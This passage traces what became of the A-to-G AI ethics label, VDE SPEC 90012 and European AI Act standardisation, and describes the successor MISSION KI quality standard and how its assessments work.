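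The Act has no equivalent of the letter grades. A high-risk system either meets the requirements or does not, so a buyer cannot tell from compliance alone which of two lawful products is more transparent. The Act requires little of systems below the high-risk threshold. Companies that want to show that they do more have to rely on voluntary schemes such as the MISSION KI quality standard, which has its own analysis of how much protection a use needs.

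## What became of the label

The AI Ethics Impact Group could not launch the label on its own. In the report it published with the Bertelsmann Stiftung in 2020, it asked European standards committees to complete the rating tables and, if they saw fit, to change which values were included and what they were called. It also wanted the European Commission to support the committees and back their standard with a law like the one behind the energy label. According to the group, some committees had already discussed parts of the proposal and mostly liked them.

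### A European standard without grades

Sebastian Hallensleben, who had led the group, later chaired JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. JTC 21 writes standards to support the EU AI Act. According to the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, once the EU has listed such a standard in its Official Journal, a system developed in accordance with it is presumed to comply with the Act.

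The companies behind VDE SPEC 90012, which completed the tables in 2022, expected it to become one of these standards. In *Digital Trust as new Approach to AI Governance*, an October 2022 talk for Bosch, Peylo (2022) said that work on a European version was under way. He hoped customers would one day be able to tell from the label whether a product complied with the AI Act. This would have changed the label's purpose, since the 2020 version showed how good a system was, regardless of what the law required.

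JTC 21 did start a project along these lines. Its 2023 work programme, on the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité, includes a standard on "Artificial Intelligence trustworthiness characterisation", a phrase also in the SPEC's title. BSI's *NWIP trustworthiness characterisation*, a notice from the British standards body, describes a proposal with almost the same name. The proposed standard would have set requirements for how providers characterise the trustworthiness of their products, using a model with a set of characteristics to assess.

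In 2024 the Portail Qualité listed an "AI trustworthiness framework" instead. BSI describes this project as a collection of high-level requirements for all sectors, with guidance on using the other standards for the AI Act. JTC 21 sent a provisional draft to the Commission in February 2025, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Work on a second part, on accuracy and robustness, began in May 2025. The abstract in *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the German standards body DIN, lists terminology, requirements and a method for adapting them to sectors, but no grades.

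JTC 21 appears to have taken up the idea of describing trustworthiness but dropped the rating, although the public descriptions don't show whether its experts debated the A to G scale. The AI Act gave them little reason to keep a scale, because a presumption of compliance requires a line between systems that comply and systems that don't. A scale from A to G provides that line only if someone chooses the lowest acceptable grade, and the SPEC doesn't specify one.

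The request for a law more clearly failed, since no EU law gives the label any status. Under the AI Act, high-risk systems must carry the CE marking, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. Manufacturers use it to declare that a product meets the legal requirements, but it doesn't show how far the product exceeds them. The Act encourages voluntary codes of conduct for systems that are not high-risk.

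The CE marking could have been used alongside a graded label. Fridges carry both, because one law keeps unacceptable models off the market and another helps buyers choose among the rest. The AI Act keeps unacceptable systems off the market but does not help buyers choose among those that remain.

### No product with the label

VDE also tried to establish the label without waiting for a law. On 10 October 2022, it agreed with Confiance.ai, a French research programme with €30 million in public funding, to create a joint label by 2023. VDE's *Franco-German alliance develops label for trustworthy artificial intelligence (AI)* (2022) lists Airbus, Renault and Thales among the French participants and Bosch, Siemens and SAP among the German ones. Hallensleben predicted that only products with the label would ultimately succeed, even outside Europe.

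The partners planned to merge their existing work into a common set of characteristics and performance indicators, closely connected to the future standards for the AI Act. According to Euro Security's *Confiance.ai and VDE join forces to create the future franco-german label* (2022), they also wanted an industrial alliance to promote the label across Europe. Sustainability had its own letter in the 2020 design but was now only a possible extension.

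In July 2023, Hallensleben described the merger of the French and German work as "ongoing" and the AI Trust Alliance as "under construction". The alliance was to license the label and keep a public database of products that had earned it.

There appears to be no public record of a product that carried the A to G label, or of the launch of the Franco-German one. The OECD's catalogue of AI tools listed no use cases for VDE's label in April 2026. This is weak evidence by itself, because the catalogue relies on users to submit use cases. But companies want a good label so they can show it to customers, so a label in use would be easy to find. VDE's 2026 overview of its AI work, *When Does Artificial Intelligence Earn Trust?*, still recommends the SPEC but doesn't mention the label. It refers companies that want a visible mark to AIQ, an auditing organisation that issues a seal of quality.

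Adra-e, an EU-funded project that supports European work on AI, data and robotics, seriously considered the label when it was looking for a trust label worth promoting. For the project's *Report on Selection of AI Trust Label* (2023), which became public in 2025, Fatemeh Ahmadi Zeleti of the University of Galway reviewed about 40 labels, certificates and codes of conduct and shortlisted 11, including VDE's label, for a detailed comparison. She also used VDE's label to test a framework for checking how well each scheme covers the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

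Ahmadi Zeleti's shortlist was supposed to include only schemes that were "developed and in use", but she didn't apply the condition strictly, so the inclusion of VDE's label doesn't show that it had users. Her shortlist includes a labelling scheme that Germany's Data Ethics Commission had only recommended, and a British fairness certificate whose criteria industry had yet to define. She also describes VDE's label as having six values, although the SPEC had reduced them to five.

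### Why companies ignored it

In *AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell (2024) called the label "by far the most developed method to assess compliance" but saw no sign that it had gained traction. She suspected that companies had too little incentive to adopt it and that it was too far removed from their legal duties. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, commissioned her proposal but did not endorse her views.

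Both explanations are plausible. From April 2021, when the Commission proposed the AI Act, companies knew roughly which legal requirements were coming. The rating would have been extra work, and no regulator or large buyer was asking for it. Without labelled products, buyers had nothing to compare, so they had no reason to ask for the rating.

Galdon Clavell also pointed out that the energy label relies on quantities that everyone accepts, such as electricity consumption, and that AI has no equivalent. Her proposal, the algo-score, avoids the problem by counting completed tasks. A developer would earn a better letter grade by appointing people responsible for AI governance, documenting its data and models, testing for fairness and security, and auditing the system after launch. It could add up to three plus signs to any letter, for example by having an independent auditor verify the information.

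Like the AI Ethics Impact Group, she rejected the approach of Nutri-Score, the food label on which fibre and protein can offset sugar and salt. She praised the AI ethics label for its minimum requirements, apparently unaware that VDE had switched to averaging in 2022. An algo-score would be easier to check than a judgement about how intelligible a system is. But a developer could complete every task on the list and still sell an unfair system. The VCIO model has this weakness to a lesser degree, because at least some of its questions are about the system itself.

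### How people read AI labels

No study seems to have tested whether people understand the AI ethics label. The closest evidence is about a different label, which also imitates the energy label but rates image-recognition models on accuracy, power draw, running time and robustness to corrupted images. For *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues showed it to 16 people, most of whom worked with AI in industry, IT or research. They discussed one label, compared it with a second, and then looked at other sources of information about the same model, including a research paper and a blog article. Finally, they discussed whom they would trust to issue labels.

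The interviewees liked how quickly they could take in the label, and it reminded one of them of shopping for a washing machine. More than 50 of their remarks were about how labels could help with decisions. But 18 remarks showed confusion about robustness, which one person thought meant that the model rarely hallucinates. Another 20 showed confusion about how the label combines its measurements into one overall letter.

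In the published version by Fischer and colleagues, the model graded A classified 63% of the test images correctly, while the model graded C classified 81% correctly. The A model was faster and used less than half as much power, which evidently counted for more than accuracy. A buyer who cared mainly about accuracy and trusted the letter would therefore choose the wrong model.

The AI ethics label has no overall letter, so it avoids this mistake. But each of its letters combines many answers, and in the SPEC's version the fairness grade covers both biased data and electronic waste. If people who work with AI misread the tested label's robustness percentage, consumers would probably find a letter for reliability or accountability even harder to interpret.

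The study also suggests that people pay more attention to a property when a label displays it. The interviewees seemed more concerned about energy use when they discussed the label than when they described their general requirements for AI. The interviewers had asked them to rate the properties on the label, so the effect may be weaker when someone is shopping. Even so, the finding is an argument against VDE's decision to remove the separate letter for the environment.

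Many interviewees wanted a central, independent authority to issue labels, but they struggled to name one. Nearly half worried that an authority might be biased or corrupt, or that companies might trick the system. Some preferred self-certification because they could run the assessment themselves and see how it worked. The 2020 proposal to require independent assessment for grades A to D would have satisfied only some of the interviewees.

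These results can reveal misunderstandings that a designer should fix, but not how common they are. The researchers recruited partly through their own networks, and five interviewees had worked with at least one of them. Nobody in the sample was completely new to AI, so it lacked ordinary consumers, one of the main audiences for the AI ethics label.

It is also unclear whether AI labels increase trust. Fischer and colleagues cite one study in which AI trust seals had positive effects and another that found no evidence of such effects. Greater trust would be beneficial only if the grades were accurate.

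### The method without the label

The VCIO model has had more success than the label. Martin and colleagues, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, found the model workable but noticed that the 2020 report never states any principles, despite its title. They added a level for principles between values and criteria. They define a value as a desirable state and a principle as a rule for action, so principles tell developers more directly what to do. They also reduced the values to three: understanding, justice and well-being. They argued that each kind of system needs its own set of indicators. This suits a developer working on one product better than it suits a label meant for comparing many.

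The MISSION KI quality standard is a more practical successor. MISSION KI was a German government initiative that ran from May 2023 to December 2025 under acatech, the national academy of science and engineering. According to VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025), VDE developed the standard with PwC Germany, TÜV AI.Lab, the AI Quality & Testing Hub and the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS. They presented it in Berlin in November 2025. It is voluntary and mainly for start-ups and smaller companies whose systems are below the AI Act's high-risk threshold.

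According to *MISSION KI*, an entry in the OECD catalogue that also lists VDE's label, the standard combines the VCIO structure with material from VDE SPEC 90012, a Fraunhofer test catalogue, and criteria for AI cloud services from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. It replaces values with six quality dimensions and has 15 criteria.

| Quality dimension | Criteria | Counterpart in the 2020 design |
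|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performance and robustness; fallback plans and general safety | Reliability |
| AI-specific cybersecurity | Resistance to attacks on AI | Part of reliability |
| Data quality, protection and governance | Data quality; personal data; proprietary data; data access | Privacy, in part |
| Non-discrimination | Avoiding unjustified bias; accessibility; stakeholder participation | Part of justice |
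| Transparency | Documentation; explainability; external communication | Transparency |
| Human oversight and control | People's capacity to act; human supervision | A factor in the risk matrix |

The standard that succeeded the 2020 label no longer treats accountability as a separate value. It also has no criteria for environmental sustainability or the working conditions of data labellers, which were the label's two unusual features. The standard builds on the 2019 ethics guidelines of the Commission's expert group on AI, but those guidelines include both accountability and environmental well-being.

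### How a MISSION KI assessment works

A company first describes its system, including its intended purpose, main components and setting of use. It then does a protection-needs analysis to decide how much each requirement matters for this use, typically on a scale of high, moderate and low. For software that optimises power distribution, for example, non-discrimination matters little because the decisions depend on technical parameters, but transparency matters a great deal because operators and authorities must be able to check why the software sent electricity where it did. The company must always assess reliability, but it can leave out other dimensions under defined conditions.

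Next, the company answers the questions in the catalogue and grades the observables from A to D. A D means the system does not meet the requirement. The company must support its grades with documents and technical tests. A digital testing portal guides it through the process, stores the evidence and gives access to testing tools. The software is open source, so anyone can inspect it.

Finally, the company compares the grades with the protection needs. A criterion with a high need requires an A, and lower needs allow lower grades. If a bus company's timetable chatbot has a high need for accessibility but gets a B for it, the chatbot fails, even with an A for everything else. Under the SPEC's averaging rule, the other grades could have made up for the B.

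This restores part of the minimum-requirements rule from 2020, but it is uncertain how much. The OECD entry says in one passage that the comparison is made criterion by criterion, and in another that it is made value by value. If only the value's overall grade counts, good accessibility could again make up for biased data. The entry also doesn't explain how several indicator grades are combined into one grade for a criterion, so under either reading a bad answer might be masked at that step.

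The order of the steps is a bigger change. In the 2020 design, a product's use was considered only after the rating, but in MISSION KI the use comes first and determines what the company has to assess. This saves small companies work, but two products that both passed may have faced different requirements.

The company also analyses its own protection needs, so Corrêa and colleagues' objection to self-imposed requirements applies more to MISSION KI than to the 2020 design. A company that underestimates the need for non-discrimination makes its own test easier. External validation is optional, so nobody else has to review the needs or the grades. For low-risk systems, this may be a reasonable trade-off for a test that small companies can afford, but a buyer should read the protection-needs analysis before relying on a pass.

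The result is a pass or a fail, with a report on how far the system meets the requirements and where it could improve. A pass means that the documented measures seem appropriate for the needs. The standard does not quantify the remaining risk. VDE suggests that public purchasers could use the criteria to compare offers. They can do this if they obtain the reports, but consumers get no equivalent of the row of letters that the 2020 group designed for them.

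The result applies only to the version the company assessed. It lapses if the company significantly modifies the system or changes its purpose, or if outside conditions change so much that the old tests no longer represent how the system performs. This is a sensible departure from the energy label, because software updates can change what an AI system does but not what a fridge does.

Neither VDE nor the OECD gives figures for pilots or completed assessments. The OECD's catalogue had no use cases for the standard in January 2026, but it was then only two months old. VDE's *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026) advertises paid help with the assessment, from an opening workshop to a final report that VDE and the customer write together. This help could make the standard easier for small companies to use, but the report is not an independent audit, because the customer pays VDE and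 helps write it.
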